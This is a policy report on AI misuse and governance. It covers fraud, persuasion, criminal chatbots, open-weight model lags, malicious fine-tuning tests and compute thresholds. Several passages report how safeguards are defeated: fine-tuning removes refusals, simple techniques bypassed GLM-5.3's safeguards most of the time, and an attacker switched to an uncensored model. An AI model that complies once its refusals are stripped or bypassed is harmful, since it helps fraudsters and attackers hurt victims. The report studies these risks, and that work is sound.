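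The study tested leading general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but any language model can write quickly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study involving some of the same researchers, compared large and small models directly. It found that extra training could make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger hosted one. Persuasion is therefore one of the clearest cases in which a fine-tune of a small text model might replace a frontier one. But the participants had agreed to sit through a conversation, so the experiments don't show that anyone could achieve this effect outside a study.

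### Fraud

The most detailed recent case is a network of more than 20 dating apps that a Chinese studio built with Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personalities talking to at least 25,000 people, who had been told the service was fully human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most 94 per person. The operators also hired real people for video calls and mixed them in with the fake profiles, about one for every three.

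Claude ran the conversations, but a small model from another company suggested replies for the hired workers, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures. The operators' instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing service. Open-weight models can also hold such conversations, so a weaker model would probably have worked, though its replies might have been less convincing. Anthropic does not say how much money the users lost.

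Other companies' cases also involve mixtures of tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency targeting young men in Indonesia that combined ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, used AI to make its existing work faster and less prone to error. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that another Cambodian operation used ChatGPT to translate, create fake personas and write messages to victims. Anthropic (2025) lists a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service selling false identities. Nearly all of these are existing types of crime that AI made easier to commit.

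OpenAI also says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams more often than to commit them. Even if this is true, the model may not reduce fraud overall, because a criminal can send the same generated message to thousands of people, while someone who asks about a suspicious message protects only themselves.

Some of the costliest frauds don't need a capable text model. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists the use of AI in this case as confirmed. It also lists many frauds from 2023 and 2024 that used cloned voices or swapped faces. Voice-cloning and face-swapping tools are specialised, and these frauds predate today's frontier models. Greater capability could still make fraud worse by allowing one criminal to deceive more people at once, but the recorded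 cases are evidence that fraud does not depend on it.

### Do criminals use fine-tuned text models?

Sellers on underground forums have advertised chatbots for criminal use since 2023. Several turned out to be ordinary general models under a new name, unlike the adapted open-weight models used for sexual imagery. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks traced two of them to Grok and to Mixtral, an open-weight general model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 Google's threat analysts reported that a supposedly custom-built criminal AI ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini.

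Sellers can also falsely claim to offer a frontier model. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. Advertisements are therefore poor evidence of which models criminals use, and the number of criminal chatbots doesn't show how many criminal fine-tunes exist.

Many fine-tunes remove a model's refusals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, identified 8,608 repositories of openly shared language models modified in this way. In his tests, 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as readily as larger ones. But a model that complies with an unsafe request may not be capable of giving useful help, and many people download these models for fiction, research or privacy.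 As with the models of celebrities on Civitai, the number of repositories shows what is available, not how often people misuse it.

Recorded criminal use is much rarer. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused a request and finish the task with an uncensored one. The Russian-speaking hackers in Google's report combined frontier models with locally hosted ones, though Otto doesn't say whether the local ones were fine-tuned. A consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The consultant designed the system to run entirely on local models, so Anthropic could not switch it off, though it could ban the consultant.

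As with AI CSAM, offline use is harder to detect, so this scarcity may partly reflect where investigators look. Talos, for example, relied mainly on files left by programs that connect to hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that an attacker may use different models at different stages, so a company may see only part of an operation.

The trade in stolen accounts is better evidence that many criminals prefer hosted models. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, underground prices for stolen access to AI services more than doubled in 2026. Buyers would have little reason to pay for stolen access if a free open model were just as good, although stricter enforcement could have raised prices by reducing supply. Stolen accounts also reduce the risk that leads members of dark-web forums to avoid hosted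 services, because the operator's logs point first to the account's legitimate owner, who also pays for the computing.

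## How do the abilities of large models reach small fine-tunes?

Criminals may pay for stolen accounts because hosted models outperform free ones, but that advantage may not last. A company can later release an open-weight model with similar abilities, and anyone can then adapt it. This has already happened with image generators, and Kamachee and colleagues describe the supply chain that developed around them.

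### From developer to app

A base model passes from its developer, through hosting sites and the people who adapt it, to app makers. Someone may also download an adapted model, adapt it again and upload the result.

Few companies can afford to train a good base model, and a handful of sites distribute most of the adaptations, but there are far more adaptations than base models or sites. Civitai reported that people used its site to train 446,000 LoRAs in 2024, on all kinds of subjects.

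The base models come from ordinary commercial developers. The main image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, come from the start-ups Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. But five of the ten video model families that Kamachee and colleagues compared come from very large companies: Alibaba's Wan 2.x, Tencent's HunyuanVideo, Nvidia's Cosmos, and ByteDance's SeedVR2 and AnimateDiff-Lightning. Wan 2.x and HunyuanVideo are among the four families that people disproportionately use for sexual content.

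### What the base provides and what adaptation adds

A model fine-tuned on twenty photographs of a face gets its photorealism almost entirely from the base model. In pre-training, the base model learns from an enormous variety of pictures how light falls on skin, how clothes fold and how a body looks from behind, which twenty photographs can't teach. Stability AI trained its first models on images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. Most of the motion in a video also comes from the base model, because still photographs contain very little information about how anything moves.

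Fine-tuning mainly adds a person's likeness. DreamBooth needed only a few pictures of a person because the model could already draw people and had just one new face to learn. Sexual content can come from either the base model or the fine-tune. Fine-tuning can also improve video quality, and some of Civitai's add-ons for video models make the videos more consistent or dynamic.

An add-on generally works only with the base model it was made for, but its maker can reuse the same photographs when a better base comes out. This probably explains why uploads of celebrity models jumped after Black Forest Labs released Flux. The makers needed no new skill to get more realistic pictures, because the improvement came from the new base. Some newer base models can also copy a face from a single reference image, without an add-on.

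### Was it access or capability that mattered in 2022?

Online communities were already sharing free software for making sexual deepfakes in 2017. But the generative adversarial networks of that time were unstable, and people could often tell their output from real photographs.

In April 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could produce roughly photorealistic pictures from a short description. OpenAI kept the weights private and filtered the training data, requests and images. It also made users register and state their intentions, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating its safeguards. Four months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. It came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, but users could switch off the filter, and Stability AI had no practical way to enforce the terms on people's own computers.

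Communities devoted to non-consensual imagery formed around Stable Diffusion within months. The security company ActiveFence estimated that online discussions about making such images of private individuals increased by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Since the two models had broadly similar abilities, capability alone can't explain why people misused one much more than the other.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open weights either, because OpenAI had also removed sexual images from the training data and Stability AI had not. Two later cases show that open weights were neither sufficient nor necessary for widespread abuse. Stable Diffusion 2 had open weights but filtered training data, and people seldom used it to make sexual images. Grok was hosted, but xAI permitted far more than OpenAI had, and users made millions of sexualised images.

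Because Stable Diffusion's weights were open, Stability AI could not correct its mistake in copies that people had already downloaded. Outsiders could also adapt the model to depict private individuals, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done with DALL-E 2.

### How far behind are open text models?

The four-month gap between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion is a single case. For text models, researchers have measured the delay more systematically by checking how much earlier a hosted model first reached an open model's test score.

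Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, both give recent estimates of general ability. For cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of models released up to June 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer estimate from Epoch AI. Both GLM models in the table come from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

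| Estimate | Ability tested | Leading open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | The best on each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

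Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different end dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Raschka's figure of 93 days includes the 29 days after the release and will keep growing until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Test scores contain random error, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data. It counted an open model as level with a hosted one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

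These estimates may still be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions, probably because developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests. The comparisons also leave out some of the best models from companies that host their own, because those models are unreleased.

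Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimated that the best open models lag the best hosted ones by 4.4 months. At its estimated rate of progress, the best hosted models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

### Why the lag is longer for whole attacks

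AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Its longer tests require a model to attack a simulated network from start to finish. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model from February 2026 on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it only matched a hosted model from November 2025.

Kimi K3 did better when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested it in July. It reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest hosted models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best hosted models did so in six or seven. Another test required models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest hosted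 models did so in 20 on average.

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular attributes the remaining gap less to missing knowledge than to lower reliability over long operations. A model that makes mistakes somewhat more often may do almost as well on short tasks and still fail most long ones. If a model completes each step correctly 98% of the time, it would finish 32 steps in a row about 52% of the time, compared with about 3% if it completes each step correctly 90% of the time. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

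AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from most of 2025, so the gap in cyber ability had narrowed by mid-2026. Barry's later figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap widened again, since Epoch AI uses different tests. However, the hosted models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI cautioned that its results could not be used to predict when open models would match them.

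### When do these abilities reach home computers?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for the abilities of the best models to reach a single gaming graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The card's 32 gigabytes of memory must hold three things:

memory needed = weights + working memory for the text + overhead

A model compressed for home use takes up about 0.54 bytes per weight. A model with 40 billion weights then needs 21.6 gigabytes for the weights, about 7.1 for a fairly short text and 2.1 for overhead. The total of 30.8 gigabytes just fits, but Kimi K3 has 70 times as many weights.

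Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best scores of models that can run on such a card and another to the best scores overall, then measured the average lag between them. The lag was about six or seven months on three measures of knowledge and reasoning, but 12 months on a measure of which answers users preferred. The 12-month figure may better reflect real use, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

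That estimate is over a year old, and the next step may take longer. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that the abilities of GLM-5.2 would fit on the same card in about 18 months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If both are right, a home computer would match GPT-5.2 roughly two years after its release. However, the 18-month forecast is one practitioner's prediction rather than a measured trend.

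Memory also limits what a home model can do. Epoch AI assumed a text of about 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, but some models now generate 20,000 tokens of reasoning before they answer. That would more than double the working memory needed and leave room for only a smaller model. The ability to carry out long cyberattacks, which need much more text still, would probably reach home computers later than the ability to give short answers.

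People who don't insist on privacy can rent a larger machine or pay someone else to run the model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the hosted Claude models of similar ability. Model size therefore matters most to people who want nobody else to see what they are doing, such as the offenders on dark-web forums.

### Why images and video are different

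Popular image generators have been small enough to run on home computers from the start, so offenders can get the best new open model on the day it is released, without the second delay that text models had. The Internet Watch Foundation's estimate that open models trail commercial ones by several months is based on casework rather than benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning, based on questions about photographs of furniture assembly. That test measures how well a model interprets pictures, so it can't be used to measure the lag in image generation.

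The lag also matters less for sexual imagery than for hacking. Defenders against hacking get better tools during the lag, so an ability that was dangerous in January may achieve less in July. A more realistic hosted image model does nothing to protect victims of sexual imagery.

### What happens when developers test the worst case?

Benchmarks usually measure a model as its developer released it, but an attacker can modify the model before using it. To see how much difference this makes, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for biological and cyber misuse before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports the test, assumes an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

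Further training easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests while preserving its general abilities. Improving its performance was harder, especially in cybersecurity.

In biology, the fine-tuned model improved considerably on many tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it got better at looking things up online. But it beat OpenAI's hosted o3 model on only one of four internal tests, by one point. On external tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training aimed at that weakness.

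In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both models and o3 failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave them hints. Most of the fine-tuned model's mistakes came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with hacking.

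OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded the fine-tuned model fell short of OpenAI's "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and its tests had gaps. The training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try to restore knowledge filtered out before pre-training. But OpenAI's budget far exceeded that of most people who make community fine-tunes, and the limited gains in cybersecurity are good evidence that narrow training can't easily make up for weak general ability.

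The comparison with o3 is less reassuring now. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and o3 scored 147.3. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.6 without any malicious fine-tuning, although its margin of error overlaps with o3's. An attacker could therefore start from a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

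The government tests of 2026 were not worst-case tests in this sense. AISI did not optimise the open models it tested and said its results probably underestimated their abilities slightly. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Fine-tunes of video models already contribute to abuse, but Kamachee and colleagues found that none of the ten developers' published reports mentioned testing a model under harmful fine-tuning.

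### Is today's frontier model the base of a later fine-tune?

Small fine-tunes usually don't get their abilities directly from the strongest frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so people later fine-tune a different model that has caught up, often from another company. That company must also choose to release the weights. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of Wan 2.x and many of its text models but offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service. The measured lag between closed and open models depends on a few such decisions and could grow if the leading open developers changed their policies.

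The argument has more support as a claim about abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model with this ability, only five months earlier. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits from such a comparison, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber tasks. Epoch's figure for the lag is longer, at six to seven months, but this doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because two models can have the same kind of ability without being equally good at it.

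However, these abilities appear in very large models, which hobbyists can't adapt at home as they do Stable Diffusion. A skilled group could rent the hardware, but OpenAI's results suggest that fine-tuning mostly removes refusals and sharpens abilities the base model already has. If the base model lacks specialised biological knowledge or can't carry out a long plan, fine-tuning on a small dataset is unlikely to add either ability.

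Some attackers also need to keep up with the frontier. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Once they fix a flaw, an open model that could have found it six months later doesn't help anyone attack the updated program. An attacker who wants new flaws in well-defended software may therefore need continuing access to the strongest models, whereas someone who makes sexual images can keep using an old one.

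That advantage lasts only if people install the fixes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but the updates containing them had not yet reached users.

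## How should frequent harm be weighed against rare catastrophe?

People use AI to make sexual deepfakes every day, while nobody is publicly known to have used it in a biological attack. A government with limited money and staff has to decide how much to spend on preventing each. Most people in this debate accept that both matter but disagree about which should come first.

### The case for putting frontier models first

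Some argue that preventing a pandemic may deserve priority even if one is unlikely, because it could kill millions of people and no later policy would bring them back. The main objection is that nobody knows how unlikely it is. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that insurers can estimate the odds of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate theirs from the rules. For AI catastrophes, there is neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, so calculations based on them can support very different policies.

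A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to act as if it were large or small. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes breaking a scenario into steps and estimating a baseline for each step, as if language models were unavailable, mainly from historical frequencies and case studies. Analysts then estimate how much the models add, and experts review the numbers. The results still depend on judgement, especially for events that have never happened, but critics can see which step to dispute.

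Another claim is that dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest general models. This fits the recent history of hacking better than that of biology, where a small specialised model designed working viruses. Being first may also matter little if other models catch up quickly. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came close to the company's best hosted model in biology, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well on a test of practical knowledge. A government that watched only the strongest model would miss others with similar abilities that people can run without supervision.

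Supporters of focusing on frontier models can reply that tests of the strongest model show what open models may be able to do some months later, which gives defenders time to prepare. This is a good reason to test frontier models early, but a weaker reason to concentrate every safeguard on them.

Supporters also argue that waiting for recorded cases would mean acting too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities advance faster than evidence about their risks. Early rules may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for more evidence may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is hardest for open-weight models because their release can't be undone.

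Precaution can also burden people who have harmed nobody. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption exports, arguing that encryption would help criminals. Courts and officials later rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. However, thin evidence can justify a few weeks of extra testing, which delays a release's benefits, much more easily than a permanent ban, which removes them altogether.

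### The case for putting recorded harms first

The simplest argument for prioritizing frequent harm is that its victims already exist. A critic could answer that people who would die in a future pandemic have just as strong a claim to protection, even though nobody can name them yet. The pandemic may never happen, but expected harm already accounts for its probability. Existing victims also need help that prevention can't give them, such as getting images removed, and that need doesn't depend on any forecast.

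The evidence for recorded harms is also stronger. Bengio and colleagues write that there is now robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media, while evidence for some future risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. But they find that data are still limited on how common the recorded harms are. Strong evidence that a harm exists doesn't show how large it is or which policy would reduce it.

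Frequent harms are easier for governments to learn from. When X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users, observers could see the number of images fall. A working safeguard against biological misuse may produce no visible change, because a year without an attack is the most likely result even if the safeguard does nothing. Governments can therefore find out sooner which measures against sexual imagery are failing.

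The most disputed argument is that speculative risks absorb attention and money. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee took a similar view. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but it warned that exaggerated fears about human extinction must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, including child sexual exploitation material. After a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday", *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked why society shouldn't care about both nearer problems and catastrophe.

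*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions some critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by increasing hype and investment. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment need not mean less concern about present harms.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable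 AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But every group in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

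The second experiment found one hint of distraction: after reading existential headlines, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not replicate it. Ratings there were an estimated 0.11 points higher, and the published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A large loss of concern therefore looks unlikely, though a very small one is still possible.

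The experiments measured people's opinions shortly after they had read a few headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do, or how ministers and charities divide their budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, makes a similar point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if people can worry about two risks at once, money an agency spends on one is not available for the other.

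Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when campaigns discuss nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, attention to present harms could increase support for AI regulation in general, including rules aimed at catastrophes.

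### How much does a model add?

A policy aimed at a model can prevent only the harm that the model adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a six-step method for assessing this marginal risk for open-weight models:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk there would be without open models.
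3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The comparison can be with older tools or with hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The exception, a 2023 study of AI CSAM, established a baseline by finding that less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated.

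Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to NCII themselves. For biological weapons, they only assessed an earlier study, so the right-hand column below combines their comments with later evidence.

| Step | NCII | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals or online groups who alter pictures of public figures or people they know | An untrained person who tries to create a pandemic virus |
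| Risk without open models | Photoshop and face swapping; people had used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020 | Much of the information is already online, but few people have the skills to use it |
| Existing defences | Platforms remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices | Controls on materials and equipment |
| Evidence of added risk | Strong: one person can fine-tune a model to depict somebody, and non-experts can then use it | Mixed: large gains on computer tasks, no clear gain in the laboratory |
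| Ease of defence | Hard once a model is public; easier against sites that share models made for abuse | Screening of DNA orders would help whether or not attackers use AI |
| Main uncertainty | Whether abuse moves to smaller or encrypted platforms | Whether practical skill remains a barrier as models improve |

An assessment has to specify the threat because the answers depend on it. A trained virologist already has the practical skills that a novice lacks and might gain something different from a model, so the two need to be assessed separately.

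In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A new fine-tune probably adds less risk now than it did then, because many image editors need only one photograph of a person. Hosted models are not always a safe alternative either, as Kapoor and colleagues warned and Grok later showed.

For biological weapons, even a small increase in probability could matter if the harm is vast, so the weak evidence of added risk in the laboratory doesn't settle the question. The method doesn't weigh a harm's severity against its probability. Its creators also acknowledge that it doesn't weigh a model's benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

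Small marginal risks can also add up. If ten releases each raised the total risk by 10%, it would grow to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰). The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore advises companies or regulators to fix a tolerable level of risk before they assess marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that developers shouldn't justify an open release merely by comparing it with their previous one. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't even compare models systematically with any baseline.

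### Should defences focus on models at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped develop the marginal-risk method, argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter can detect a suspicious pattern of messages. They would rather strengthen such defences than try to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they consider unenforceable. In their 2026 reply they concede that the transition will not be smooth by default, that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted hacking, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

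Their argument about context applies less well to NCII. A request to undress the person in a photograph already contains most of the information a model needs to refuse it. A filter that blocks the picture later can't undo its creation. A review on the legal website Jotwell also notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of bioweapons real but say existing defences against bioterrorism would also work against attackers who use AI. That is plausible if AI gives attackers the same information they could find elsewhere. But if AI greatly increases the number of people able to attempt an attack, defences that were adequate against a few experts may not be enough.

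Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, widespread problems such as inequality, job losses and the erosion of trust matter far more than catastrophes. They don't simply put today's recorded abuse first either.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on risks at the frontier because scientists understand them least, so this choice is not evidence that frontier risks are larger. Bengio and colleagues present the report as a complement to assessments of AI's broader effects, and they make no policy recommendations.

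### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that abuse causes one million units of harm every year with certainty, and that a catastrophe causing one billion units has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year. Then

expected yearly harm = probability × size of harm

abuse: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 units

catastrophe: 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 units

The expected harms are equal, but after ten years a record of past incidents would almost certainly show harm only from the abuse. The abuse would have caused ten million units of harm by then, and there would be a 99% chance that the catastrophe had not happened.

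The result also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, and estimates of AI risk can easily differ by a factor of 100. If the yearly chance were one in ten thousand, the expected harm from catastrophe would be a tenth of that from abuse, but at one in a hundred it would be ten times as large as that from abuse.

AI might not cause all of this harm. If the chance of catastrophe without AI were 0.8 in a thousand, AI would add 0.2 in a thousand, or 200,000 expected units a year. The same correction applies to abuse, since some people would have made forgeries without AI.

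### Harm prevented per unit of effort

Even a correct total doesn't show where to spend the next million dollars, because a large problem may be hard to reduce and a smaller one easy. The more useful quantity is

harm prevented per unit of effort = (expected harm before − expected harm after) / cost

Suppose $1 million could either reduce the abuse by 5% or reduce the probability of the catastrophe by 1%. Although the two problems are equally large, spending the money on abuse would do five times as much good, because it would prevent 50,000 units a year instead of 10,000. If the same sum could reduce the probability of the catastrophe by 20%, spending it on the catastrophe would be better, because that would prevent 200,000 units a year.

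The answer can change as spending grows. The cheapest measures against a problem usually come first, and later ones achieve less for the same money. A government that always funds the most effective remaining measure will therefore probably spend something on both problems.

All this assumes that both kinds of harm can be measured in the same unit. There is no natural way to weigh a death in a pandemic against the distress of a teenager whose classmates have shared a fake nude picture of her. Researchers could count victims, images or years of suffering, and each choice would give a different total. Totals also don't show who is harmed, and the victims of NCII are mostly women and girls.

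Some people count everyone who would never be born after human extinction as part of the loss, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, can make the harm unfathomably large. On that view, even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction could outweigh any reduction in recorded abuse. Others reject such calculations, or believe that governments have a duty to protect children from sexual exploitation regardless of the result.

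Partial comparisons are still possible. In the first version of the example, spending on abuse prevents five times as many units, so a government would have reason to prefer spending on the catastrophe only if it thinks a unit of catastrophe matters more than five times as much as a unit of abuse. It can debate whether that view is reasonable without settling on an exact exchange rate. But it would also need to know how much harm each measure prevents, and that figure would rest largely on expert judgement, especially for biological misuse.

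## What do training-compute thresholds catch and miss?

A government that concentrates on frontier models needs a rule for identifying them. The European Union and three American states mainly count the operations used in training. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), and the states' threshold is ten times higher.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for what this report calls a general model. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated legal text from July 2026, presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the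 weights. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The test is whether it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. Developers of these models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but those who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions above and below the threshold.

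Anyone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, delayed rules for high-risk AI systems. But the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce that chapter only since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until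 August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 applies to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning. But a hobbyist who adapts a frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the law covers only those who use that much compute themselves. Every frontier developer must publish a report about each new model. Those whose yearly revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes.

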